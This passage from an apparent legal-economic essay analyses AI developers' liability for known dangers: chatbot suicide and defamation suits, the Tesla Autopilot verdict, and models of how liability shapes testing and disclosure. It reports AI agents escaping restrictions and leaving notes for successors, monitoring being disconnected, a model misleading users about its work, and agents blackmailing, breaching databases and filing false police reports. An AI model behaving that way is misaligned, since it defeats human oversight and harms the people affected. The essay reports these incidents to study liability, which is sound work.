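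Some of the Raines' evidence about what OpenAI knew comes from the company's written instructions for its models. In July 2022, OpenAI instructed its models to refuse any conversation about self-harm. Before it released GPT-4o in May 2024, it told the model not to "change or quit the conversation", though also not to encourage self-harm. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, called the change an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

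The instructions show that OpenAI had thought about suicidal users, so it could hardly call such conversations unforeseeable, but they do not prove that it knew the new rule was more dangerous. OpenAI could argue that a flat refusal leaves a person in crisis with nobody to talk to.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut short GPT-4o's safety testing to launch before a Google product, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains the same allegations in a related case. Carrier's lawyers claim that OpenAI squeezed months of testing into a week, and quote an employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

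If these allegations are true, they are strong evidence of negligence, because a reasonable developer would probably have listened to its own safety staff. They are weaker evidence for punishment, because staff who ask for more testing are warning that the company doesn't yet know how the model behaves, not reporting that it encourages suicide. Altman's alleged role would, however, help show that the company's leadership made the decision.

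According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. These arguments concern causation and would not rebut the allegations about what OpenAI knew.

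OpenAI could argue that it did not know GPT-4o was dangerous because the model had passed its safety tests, but the strength of that defense would depend on what the tests covered. A model that responds well to single messages about suicide may respond badly after months of conversation with the same person. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Because this was four months after Adam's death, the acknowledgment is not direct evidence of what the company knew while he was alive, but someone harmed later in a long conversation could cite it as evidence that OpenAI had notice.

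The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) groups the Raines' case with other ChatGPT cases in the California courts. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that, in October 2026, lawyers expected four new cases to join the group. A separate federal suit alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling concerned the suit's overlap with the state cases, not what OpenAI knew.

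### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

An earlier case tested whether one company can be liable for what it knew about another's chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the app. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on similar technology.

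In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. Garcia alleged that Google's staff had considered the technology too dangerous to release. Conway accepted that, if this was true, Google could plausibly have known it was helping Character Technologies distribute a defective product.

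At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that Google knew anything. A jury will not decide what Google knew either, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

Maimonides ruled that a forewarned ox became ordinary again when its owner sold it. Under Garcia's theory, a similar transfer would not cancel a company's notice of a danger. If engineers leave to develop a risky technology elsewhere, their old employer still knows what it learned about the danger and may be liable if it keeps helping them.

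### *Benavides v. Tesla*

*Benavides v. Tesla* went further than the chatbot cases because a jury decided that the maker of an automated system deserved punishment. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

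The plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew drivers relied on Autopilot too much and used it on roads it was not designed for. The National Transportation Safety Board had warned the company about this in 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash elsewhere in Florida, and recommended that Tesla limit the system to suitable roads and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention. Bolado (2025) reported in *Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash* that the judge found enough evidence of what Tesla knew to let the jury consider punitive damages.

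The Board's warning about inattentive drivers closely matches what McGee did. The Board is a public body and issued the warning about 19 months before the crash, although it could only make recommendations.

Tesla maintained that it never meant Autopilot to replace an attentive driver, but Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, notes that the company's own descriptions of the system made bold claims. The jury held McGee 67 percent responsible for the crash and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, so Tesla owed 33 percent of $129 million, or about $42.6 million, in compensation. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which raised the total it owed to nearly six times its share of the compensation.

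Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Business groups filed arguments supporting Tesla that July. The appeal was still pending then, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). A Washington Legal Foundation lawyer argues in the group's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive damages award has no legal basis because the jury put most of the blame on the driver.

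This argument confuses McGee's share of the blame with Tesla's knowledge of the danger. McGee's share reduces the compensation Tesla owes, but it doesn't show that Tesla was unaware of the danger the Board had described, which was drivers like McGee. The Chamber's objection to a duty to adopt "non-standard" features is more persuasive. If other carmakers also let drivers use such systems on unsuitable roads, Tesla's decision looks less like an outrageous departure from normal practice.

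### Knowing that a system makes mistakes

Every developer knows that its models sometimes make mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court considered whether that knowledge is enough to make a developer liable for a particular mistake. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had filed. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

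Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. One reason was that Riehl had seen warnings about ChatGPT's errors and had not believed the accusation. Another was that Walters, as a public figure, had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Cason held that OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not amount to knowing that this statement was false. The claim also failed under the lower standard of negligence, because Walters had not shown that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer would.

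Ulpian's rule for Roman masters was similar: a master owed the full amount only if he knew about the particular wrong. American animal law is stricter, because an owner who knows that a dog tends to bite is liable even without foreseeing the particular bite. When an agent damages a computer system or injures someone, claims against its developer usually depend on what the developer could have foreseen, not on whether it knew about the specific act, so *Walters* is a weak precedent for developers in those cases.

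The answer in *Walters* might have been different if the plaintiff had told OpenAI about the false accusation and ChatGPT had then repeated it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that a company should be liable if it learns of a specific falsehood and does not take reasonable steps to block it. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta, alleging that its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6 attack on the U.S. Capitol and continued to do so for months after he notified the company in August 2024. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court decided what his warning had required the company to do. That October, Starbuck sued Google, again alleging that false statements continued after he complained.

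Such a warning covers very little. If Meta's chatbot stops linking Starbuck to the Capitol attack but falsely accuses him of a different crime, Meta could say that it had no notice of the new accusation. Starbuck could reply that Meta already knew the chatbot tended to invent crimes for him. Rav Pappa and Rav Zevid had a similar argument about whether an ox that gores other oxen also counts as forewarned with respect to donkeys.

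### Warnings about escaping agents

State attorneys general have made both broad and narrow allegations of knowledge. Florida made a broad one in June 2026, accusing OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it harmed users (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). Eight more states sued on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix, these states' complaints also raise concerns about "rogue" agents, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

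The August letter about Hugging Face is narrower. The attorneys general cite press reports of three warning signs:

- An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, explaining how agents could get free of OpenAI's internal restrictions.
- In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected.
- Employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data that the company's many simultaneous evaluations produced.

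The notes are the best evidence of a dangerous propensity because they concern the same kind of act as the later escape. The employees' overwork is evidence of poor supervision, which matters for negligence but doesn't show what the agents tend to do. The disconnected monitoring could be evidence of a dangerous propensity or of poor supervision, depending on whether an agent or a person disconnected it.

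The attorneys general also allege that OpenAI did not realize its agents had escaped until Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to the FBI. If so, OpenAI was more like the owner of a dog with a bad record who has not checked the gate than the Roman master who watches his slave commit a wrong and could stop it. The letter asks the company to preserve records of any earlier intrusions and of staff concerns about testing, which would help show how bad the agents' record was.

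In November 2026, four advocacy groups made the broad allegation that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX know that their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions" (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups want a court order, not damages. They list incidents including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

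The general allegation is easy to prove because the companies publish similar statements themselves. The incidents would be more useful to a victim seeking damages, because each gives the developer notice of a particular kind of act. For example, the health database incident would help someone whose medical records an agent later took, but it would be of little use to someone an agent had falsely reported to the police.

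### Negligent supervision

Employers can be liable for failing to supervise an employee they had reason to distrust. In New York, the victim must show that the employer knew or should have known of the employee's "propensity" for the conduct that caused the injury, a word courts also use for dogs. The employer, unlike the owner of a dog known to be vicious, is liable only if it was careless.

The state's highest court applied this rule to a fraud in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). Andrew Caspersen, who worked for a subsidiary of the investment bank PJT Partners, persuaded a charitable foundation to put about $25 million into a fake investment. The foundation alleged that Caspersen had already diverted millions of dollars in fees, and that his employer would have discovered this if it had properly investigated the missing money. The court allowed the negligent-supervision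 claim to proceed but, as in *Flanders*, decided only that the victim should have a chance to prove what the defendant knew or should have known.

The decision matters for AI because the foundation lost only money. Negligence law usually protects people against injury and property damage, but not against purely financial loss caused by a stranger. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making plausible predictions about the market. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's tips cannot sue the trader for negligence. Under the same rule, a developer might owe nothing if a user tells its agent to keep an online business profitable and the agent defrauds a customer. Judge Singas, dissenting in *Moore*, thought the rule should have defeated the foundation's claim too. The majority disagreed and emphasized the warning signs in Caspersen's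 past.

Ramakrishnan argues that courts should go further with AI and impose a duty on developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. Many developers have already promised governments that they will guard against such behavior. They are also more closely connected to an agent that does wrong than an employer is to an employee, because they made the agent and its tendencies.

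*Moore* supports this only in part. PJT allegedly had reason to suspect Caspersen because of what he had done. Ramakrishnan would rely partly on evidence that various models behaved deceptively in tests, which is more like evidence that some bankers commit fraud. A developer such as OpenAI, which found that GPT-6.1 Astra misled users about what it had done, would be in a position much closer to PJT's. The comparison might even favor the victim, because a finding about a model applies to every copy of it, while an employee's record is evidence about only one person.

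### The behavioral malfunction rule

A victim of an AI agent may be unable to prove what the developer knew or did wrong. The developer holds the test records, and few people outside the industry can interpret them. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent experts may not want to testify against the leading developers, because they used to work for them or depend on them for access to models.

He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule. A victim who proved that a model had behaved in an egregiously wrong way could take the negligence claim to a jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. He suggests two tests for a malfunction: whether the act would have been seriously unlawful and harmful if a person had done it, and whether it violated a clear expectation of safety held by users or the public.

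If an AI agent emptied a stranger's bank account, ordinary negligence law would require the stranger to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and the stranger would probably need an expert to explain it. Under the malfunction rule, evidence of the theft would be enough for a trial. If the jury decided that the developer had been careful, the developer would still owe nothing.

The rule builds on an old principle called *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a jury can infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless, because barrels rarely fall out of windows otherwise. Many states have a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction.

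A model can misbehave even after a careful developer has tested it extensively and found nothing, so a single theft is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel. Ramakrishnan's better argument is that developers have the evidence, and the prospect of a trial would give them a reason to explain what they did to prevent the theft.

The rule would make it less important for victims to prove notice, but it would not make developers strictly liable. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes account of the benefits a risky technology brings to other people. A victim who wanted punitive damages would still have to prove conscious disregard.

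### Dangerous users

A developer's knowledge that its model is dangerous is different from knowledge that a particular user is. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who know or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a similar dispute over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. Even if OpenAI is right, a victim could argue that the company knew ChatGPT tended to encourage violent users. The *Raine* case raises both issues. The family alleges that OpenAI's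 software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, which would be a warning about him, not the model. A court would also have to decide whether the company knows what its software has flagged if no employee has read it.

### When developers and deployers know different things

The developer and the deployer of an AI agent often know different things. The developer has run the evaluations and may know that the model sometimes deletes files without asking. The deployer knows which files the agent can reach and whether anyone has backed them up. In a negligence claim, a court would judge each company by what it knew or should have known.

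Warnings can give the deployer notice of what the developer has learned. If a company reads in a system card that a model sometimes takes destructive actions, and then gives the model full control of a customer database, it will have difficulty arguing that the loss of the database was unforeseeable. But a small shop that buys a customer-service agent through a reseller may never have heard of system cards, so a developer that wants to rely on its warning would do better to send it to the shop in plain language.

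A deployer can also give the developer notice. If a deployer reports that an agent locked an innocent customer in a shop, that notice could affect the developer's liability to customers of every other shop using the same model. If the deployer doesn't report the incident, the developer may have no actual knowledge of it. A court would then have to ask whether the developer should have been monitoring how deployers used the agent.

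A deployer can be liable without knowing about the model's faults. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal held Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate, and did not require proof that the airline knew the chatbot made mistakes.

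Ramakrishnan thinks other companies should sometimes be liable alongside the developer. His hypothetical examples are a cloud provider that keeps supplying computing power despite strong evidence that a developer's model regularly detains innocent people, and a testing firm that grossly fails to check for such behavior. For many such companies, though, he suggests requiring gross negligence or recklessness instead of ordinary carelessness, and he would consider exempting nonprofit testers altogether.

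## Why liability for known dangers can discourage testing

An AI developer that tests a model and finds that it will break into other people's computers can repair the fault, but the test also creates a record that a victim could later use to prove notice. A developer that skipped the test has no such record and, where liability rises with notice, may owe less for the same harm, which can discourage testing. Halligan made a similar objection to New York's old rule on dogs. The objection is stronger for AI models because many of their faults appear only when someone pays to look for them.

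### When the injurer pays either way

In theory, liability doesn't discourage testing if injurers pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they knew of the danger. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that would cause harm of 100. Without precautions, its probability is 15 percent, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the probability to 10 percent, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts it to 8 percent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best for society, and it is also cheapest for a strictly liable injurer, who pays for both the precautions and the accidents.

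The same reasoning applies to learning about a danger. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered injurers who do not know how much harm they might do. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell showed that strict liability leads such injurers to gather the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the result depends on details such as whether the court looks only at the injurer's precautions or also at the decision not to find out more.

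Under strict liability in Shavell's sense, injurers are equally liable whether or not they knew of the danger. The Restatement's rule for dogs makes owners strictly liable only once they have notice of the danger, so Shavell's result does not show that a notice rule will encourage testing.

### The share an untested developer pays

A simple model shows when a notice rule discourages testing. Suppose an AI system is dangerous with probability q and, if dangerous, causes harm H. A perfect test costs c, and a full repair costs R. A developer that finds the danger repairs it, because it would otherwise owe at least H. A developer that does not test pays only a share s of any harm.

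Testing costs c + qR on average, and not testing costs qsH. The developer therefore tests only if

s > (c/q + R)/H.

Suppose an agent has a dangerous flaw with probability q = 0.2, the flaw would cause harm of H = 100, a test that reveals it costs c = 2, and repairing it costs R = 30. The developer gains from testing only if it must pay more than (c/q + R)/H = (10 + 30)/100 = 0.4 of the harm. A developer that pays half the harm will therefore test, but one that gets a free first bite, and so pays nothing for a danger it didn't know about, will not. If the repair costs 45, the threshold rises to 0.55 and paying half the harm is no longer enough to make the developer test.

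| What an untested developer pays | Expected cost of not testing | Tests if the repair costs 30 (expected cost 8)? | Tests if the repair costs 45 (expected cost 11)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No | No |
| Half the harm | 10 | Yes | No |
| All the harm | 20 | Yes | Yes |

With the more expensive repair, testing still lowers the total cost to everyone from 20 to 11. But under half damages, the developer saves 1 by not testing, even though this raises the total cost by 9.

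The problem is worse when dangers are rare. The term c/q is the average amount a developer spends on tests for each danger it finds. If only one model in 20 is dangerous, c/q is 40 and the threshold is 0.7, even with the cheaper repair. Testing would still be worthwhile for society, because testing and any repair would cost 3.5 on average, compared with an expected harm of 5. But a developer that didn't test and owed half damages would expect to pay only 2.5.

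The share s also depends on whether victims can prove their claims and how much the developer can pay. If the law makes a developer pay in full but only two victims in five can prove their claims, s is effectively 0.4. A developer with assets of 30 can pay at most 0.3 of a harm of 100. A nearly bankrupt company is in much the same position as the owner of a worn-out ox who had not yet been warned and could lose only the value of the ox.

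Insurance can also discourage people from learning about a danger. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider a cautious injurer who can learn, at no cost, whether an accident would do a lot of harm or a little. The information helps the injurer choose precautions, but premiums rise if it shows that the harm would be large. An injurer who stays ignorant can buy insurance at an average price and avoid that risk, so even free information may not be worth having. Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that insurers usually renew liability policies every year and can raise the price after a bad record, which restores some of the incentive to be careful.

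### Harm that remains after a repair

In the model so far, a repair removes the whole danger, but repairs to real AI systems often do not. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, for example, newer AI models behaved better than Mythos 5 but still took severely harmful actions in many runs.

Suppose the repair costs 30 and reduces the harm from 100 to 20. If the developer is fully liable whether or not it tested, testing costs 2 + 0.2 × (30 + 20) = 12 and not testing costs 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the developer tests. But if a court charges it three times the remaining harm because it knew of the danger, testing costs 2 + 0.2 × (30 + 60) = 20, the same as not testing. With any heavier penalty, the developer would be better off not testing.

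Even without punishment, a developer can save money by not testing. Under a rule that charges half for unknown dangers and the full amount for known ones, not testing costs 10 and testing costs 12, even though the developer that tests removes four-fifths of the danger.

The risk of discouraging testing is a reason to reserve punishment for developers that knew of a danger and failed to respond reasonably. The usual test of conscious disregard does roughly that, but its effect on testing depends on whether juries can distinguish a developer that tried to fix a danger from one that ignored it.

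### Keeping bad results quiet

A bad test result can also drive customers away. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines whether the law should make companies reveal what they learn about their products. In the paper's model, each company sells a different product and can pay to find out how harmful it is. Buyers know how risky such products are in general, but can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has a bad result or never ran a test.

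If companies owe nothing for harm, requiring them to disclose test results gives buyers more of what the companies already know, but it also gives the companies less reason to test. They can no longer publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones, as they could if disclosure were voluntary.

Suppose half of all products are dangerous. A company earns 100 if buyers know its product is safe and 30 if they know it is dangerous. If the law requires companies to disclose test results, silence means the company has not tested, and it earns 60. A company that tests earns 65 on average, a gain of 5. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers are more suspicious of silence, and a silent company earns perhaps 50. A company that tests can now stay silent after a bad result, so it earns either 100 or 50, for an average of 75 and a gain of 25. If the test costs 10, the company will run it only if it is allowed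 to hide a bad result.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure is better if the extra good news that reaches buyers is worth more than the bad news companies conceal, and the additional tests don't cost too much. The same is true under negligence, because in their model companies take enough care to avoid liability and buyers still bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability, the choice of rule makes no difference. Buyers don't need to know the risk because they know they will be fully compensated, and companies set prices that reflect the risk.

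The model's result depends on conditions that often don't hold for AI. The people at risk in the model are customers, who can refuse to buy. Hugging Face was not a customer for the agents that attacked it, so no warning on OpenAI's product page would have protected it. Full compensation also doesn't make information useless if the harm is a death. The model also excludes the possibility that one company's results reveal something about its competitors' products, although Anthropic's blackmail experiment revealed something about the products of several other developers.

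Polinsky and Shavell add that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure, since companies could no longer respond by testing less. They doubt that regulators know enough to set perfect testing rules. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one.

### Untested chemicals

Wendy Wagner described a similar problem with toxic products in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). She argued that American liability law can reward manufacturers for not studying the long-term effects of their chemicals. A victim generally has to prove that a substance can cause their disease. Without the necessary research, the victim will probably lose, so the company best placed to do that research has little reason to pay for it.

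In *Eliminating General Causation*, published the same year, Margaret Berger proposed that courts stop requiring victims to prove that a manufacturer's substance can cause their disease. The manufacturer would instead be liable for failing to develop and share the information about risk that it should have. This would remove the reward for ignorance, but it could also make a company pay for diseases its product did not cause.

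A gap in safety research doesn't by itself show that a company feared lawsuits. Long studies are expensive, and their results may help competitors that did not pay for them. Still, s can be close to zero in these cases, and under the simple model few companies will test unless they have another reason to.

### Mock juries and carmakers

Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) offers more direct evidence on how juries treat companies that study a danger. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the carmaker had analyzed the risk before deciding against a safety improvement. Participants were more likely to favor punitive damages when the company had systematically compared the risk with the cost of reducing it.

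Jurors punished a company more heavily when it put a higher value on life. This is perverse, because a company that puts a higher value on life will find more safety improvements worth making. Viscusi attributes the result to jurors using the company's figure as a starting point for their award. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.1 million in 2013. A carmaker that used this figure would be following the government's method, but it would also give a jury a large number to start from.

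Viscusi sees the same reaction in real trials. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. Viscusi thinks the jury awarded this much partly because the company had analyzed fire risks and the cost of design changes. Another jury ordered Chrysler to pay $250 million in punitive damages for the death of Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened. Chrysler had estimated that a stronger latch would cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. An appeals court later threw out the punitive award.

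These cases and the experiment concern companies that studied a danger and then did not fix it. They show less about companies that test a product and fix the dangers they find. A juror might reasonably think worse of someone who considered a 50-cent repair and rejected it than of someone who never considered it. Viscusi answers that the punishment should depend on whether the decision was a good one, and some participants in the experiment punished companies whose analysis was sound.

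The experiment also differs from a trial, where jurors argue with one another and a judge can reduce the award. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than the jury-eligible citizens. In a later experiment, described in his *Punitive Damages: How Jurors Fail to Promote Efficiency*, awards varied with how the lawyers presented the company's analysis, so a good explanation may help the company.

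MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the original result unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto. But he repeats the story that Ford rejected an $11 repair to the Pinto after weighing costs and benefits. Schwartz had shown nine years earlier that the famous memo was about something else. Companies may have reason to fear how people will retell their analyses, even if what they did was defensible.

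Viscusi argues that carmakers responded by giving up such studies. In 2014 regulators fined General Motors (GM) $35 million for failing to report a faulty ignition switch that had caused 13 documented deaths. The company's 315-page investigation mentioned no systematic safety study of the switch or of any other part. GM had instructed staff to avoid certain words, including "defect". Viscusi traces this culture to how courts had treated the industry's earlier risk analyses, and proposes legal protection for companies that conduct them.

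This inference is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that neglect was cheap. The fine was the legal maximum, yet it came to about $2.7 million a death, less than a third of the value the government places on preventing one. Ignorance also did not protect the company for long, since it later recalled 29 million vehicles for the switch and other defects.

### What frontier developers might avoid learning

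Ramakrishnan thinks relying on liability alone is "in certain respects perverse". The most advanced models pose new risks that nobody understands well, and the public depends largely on their developers to discover them. The prospect of lawsuits gives those developers a reason to investigate less and publish less. In Ramakrishnan's view, no change to the liability rules can fully solve this problem, so governments or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers investigate.

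Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve this problem. The developer would pay whether or not it knew of the danger, but a victim would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Evidence of this would be more damaging to the developer than it is now, because the victim would no longer have to prove carelessness as well. For example, if an unidentified agent empties a bank account, a developer's research into how its own agents hide their tracks might help the victim identify the agent.

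Suppose that, in the earlier example, the repair still leaves harm of 20, the developer is strictly liable, and victims can prove causation 55 percent of the time. Not testing costs the developer an expected 0.2 × 0.55 × 100 = 11. If testing does not affect what victims can prove, it costs 2 + 0.2 × (30 + 0.55 × 20) = 10.2, so the developer tests. If the test records make causation certain, testing costs 2 + 0.2 × (30 + 20) = 12, and the developer does better not to test.

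Rane reaches a similar conclusion from the law of foreseeability, which grew out of shared experience. People can usually predict what other people will do, so judges can ask what an ordinary reasonable person would have expected. AI systems can sound human while behaving in ways no human would, so ordinary people are poor at predicting the harm these systems will do. Developers could predict more of it by studying their systems, but they currently have the least incentive to do so. Rane calls this the "foreseeability paradox".

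Rane and Ramakrishnan both want outside rules on testing, but Rane is more optimistic about what courts can do. Under Rane's proposal, regulators would make developers test their systems and publish the results, and courts would then judge each party by how responsibly it had acted on what it could have known about the system. Rane sees foreseeability as the foundation for the solution, while Ramakrishnan stresses what liability cannot achieve by itself.

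### Charging developers for what they should have found

Courts usually deal with deliberate ignorance through constructive knowledge, which treats a developer as knowing what it should have known. Skipping a test therefore doesn't protect a developer from liability if the court decides the developer should have run it.

In the simple model, suppose an untested developer normally owes nothing but must pay in full whenever a court finds constructive knowledge. Testing is then worthwhile only if courts make that finding in more than 40 percent of cases with the cheaper repair, or more than 55 percent with the more expensive one. If the untested developer already owes half, the 55 percent threshold falls to 10 percent, because the court has to make up only a small shortfall. Partial liability before notice therefore makes constructive knowledge much more effective at encouraging testing, even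 if courts often fail to find it.

To prove constructive knowledge of a danger in an untested model, a victim has to identify a test, show that a reasonable developer would have run it, and prove what it would have found. The last step may be easier for AI than for dogs or cars, because experts can run the test after the accident if the developer has kept the model, much as Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript. But the experts would know what to look for by then, so the test may seem more obvious than it was before the accident.

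Once outside evaluators publish a way to test whether agents attack systems beyond their assigned targets, other developers can also hardly claim that nobody had thought of such a test. This helps future victims, but it gives companies another reason to discourage publication.

A developer that deliberately avoids a test may also leave evidence of doing so. If a lawyer emails engineers advising them not to examine a suspected fault because the results would be awkward in court, a jury could treat this as wilful blindness. The email might harm the developer more than the test would have, but this remedy does not reach tests that nobody proposed.

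Another approach is to reward testing by making diligence a defense. Rane proposes that courts presume, among other things, that AI behavior is less predictable than human behavior. A developer could rebut these presumptions by, for example, publishing a full analysis of its model's behavior or having independent testers examine the model on a representative sample of its real uses. The evidence would have to be verifiable.

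In the example with remaining harm of 20, suppose the defense excuses a developer that tests and repairs its model, while a developer that doesn't test pays for all the harm. Testing and repair cost the developer an average of 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8, compared with 20 if it doesn't test. This gives it a strong incentive to test, but victims bear the remaining harm, which averages 4. The defense can even encourage tests that are not worth their cost. If the test cost 11, testing and repair would cost society 21, more than the 20 it would lose without them. The developer would still test, because it would pay 17 instead of 20.

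Louis Kaplow and Shavell raised a similar concern about negligence in another 1992 paper. An injurer can escape all liability by learning how much care the law requires and taking that much, so it may spend too much on information. A notice rule can therefore lead a developer to test too little or too much, depending on what it gains from testing.

### Customers and competitors

Developers also have reasons to test that are unrelated to liability. They need to know what a model can do before they can sell it, and customers will abandon a coding agent that deletes their files. A developer's own staff are often the first to use a new model, so its faults can damage the company's systems before anyone else's.

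AI companies do not seem to fear notice above everything else, since they have kept testing as the lawsuits against them multiplied. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. Anthropic searched its own records and reported incidents that outsiders might never have connected with it.

But these examples cannot show how much testing developers have skipped for fear of liability, because skipped tests produce no results to publish. The examples also come from large companies whose reputations depend partly on safety. A small, little-known developer with few assets has less to lose from a scandal and can avoid more of the cost of a lawsuit by going bankrupt.

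Reputation also protects customers better than strangers. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers grow suspicious of a silent company because they will suffer if its product is dangerous. A business choosing an AI agent will want to know whether the agent leaks the business's own data, but it has much less reason to ask whether the agent might break into a stranger's server.

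## Legal duties to test, record and report

Lawmakers can require a company to look for dangers, record what it finds and report the worst findings within days, instead of waiting for it to learn of a danger. Each of these duties makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know. At Eshnunna, the ward authorities gave an owner notice by warning him about his ox, whereas a modern reporting law requires the owner to warn the authorities.

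### Dangerous consumer products

American makers of heaters, toys and treadmills have had a legal duty to report dangerous products for decades. Under Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer, distributor or retailer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

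The Commission's rules also rely on constructive knowledge, treating a company as knowing what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care, even if it left them unread. A company that knowingly fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $120,000 for each violation and up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations. Knowledge here includes what a reasonable person in the company's position would have known.

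In 2023 the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay just over $19 million, mostly for reporting too late that its Tread+ treadmill could pull people underneath. Peloton began receiving complaints in 2018. By the time it reported the problem in March 2021, it had received more than 150, and a child had died.

Another provision of the Act resembles the rule of three gorings. If three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within a set two-year period, the manufacturer must report them to the Commission.

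The reports are of limited use to victims. The Commission usually can't publish a section 15(b) report unless the company agrees, or the Commission takes formal action or finds that public safety requires publication. A company can also deny in its report that the product is defective. Federal appeals courts have generally refused to let victims sue over a failure to report. But people who sue over the injury itself can ask a court to order the company to hand over its test results and the complaints it received. Sending a report to the Commission does not make those records secret.

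### California's SB 53

California took a similar approach to AI in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026. SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

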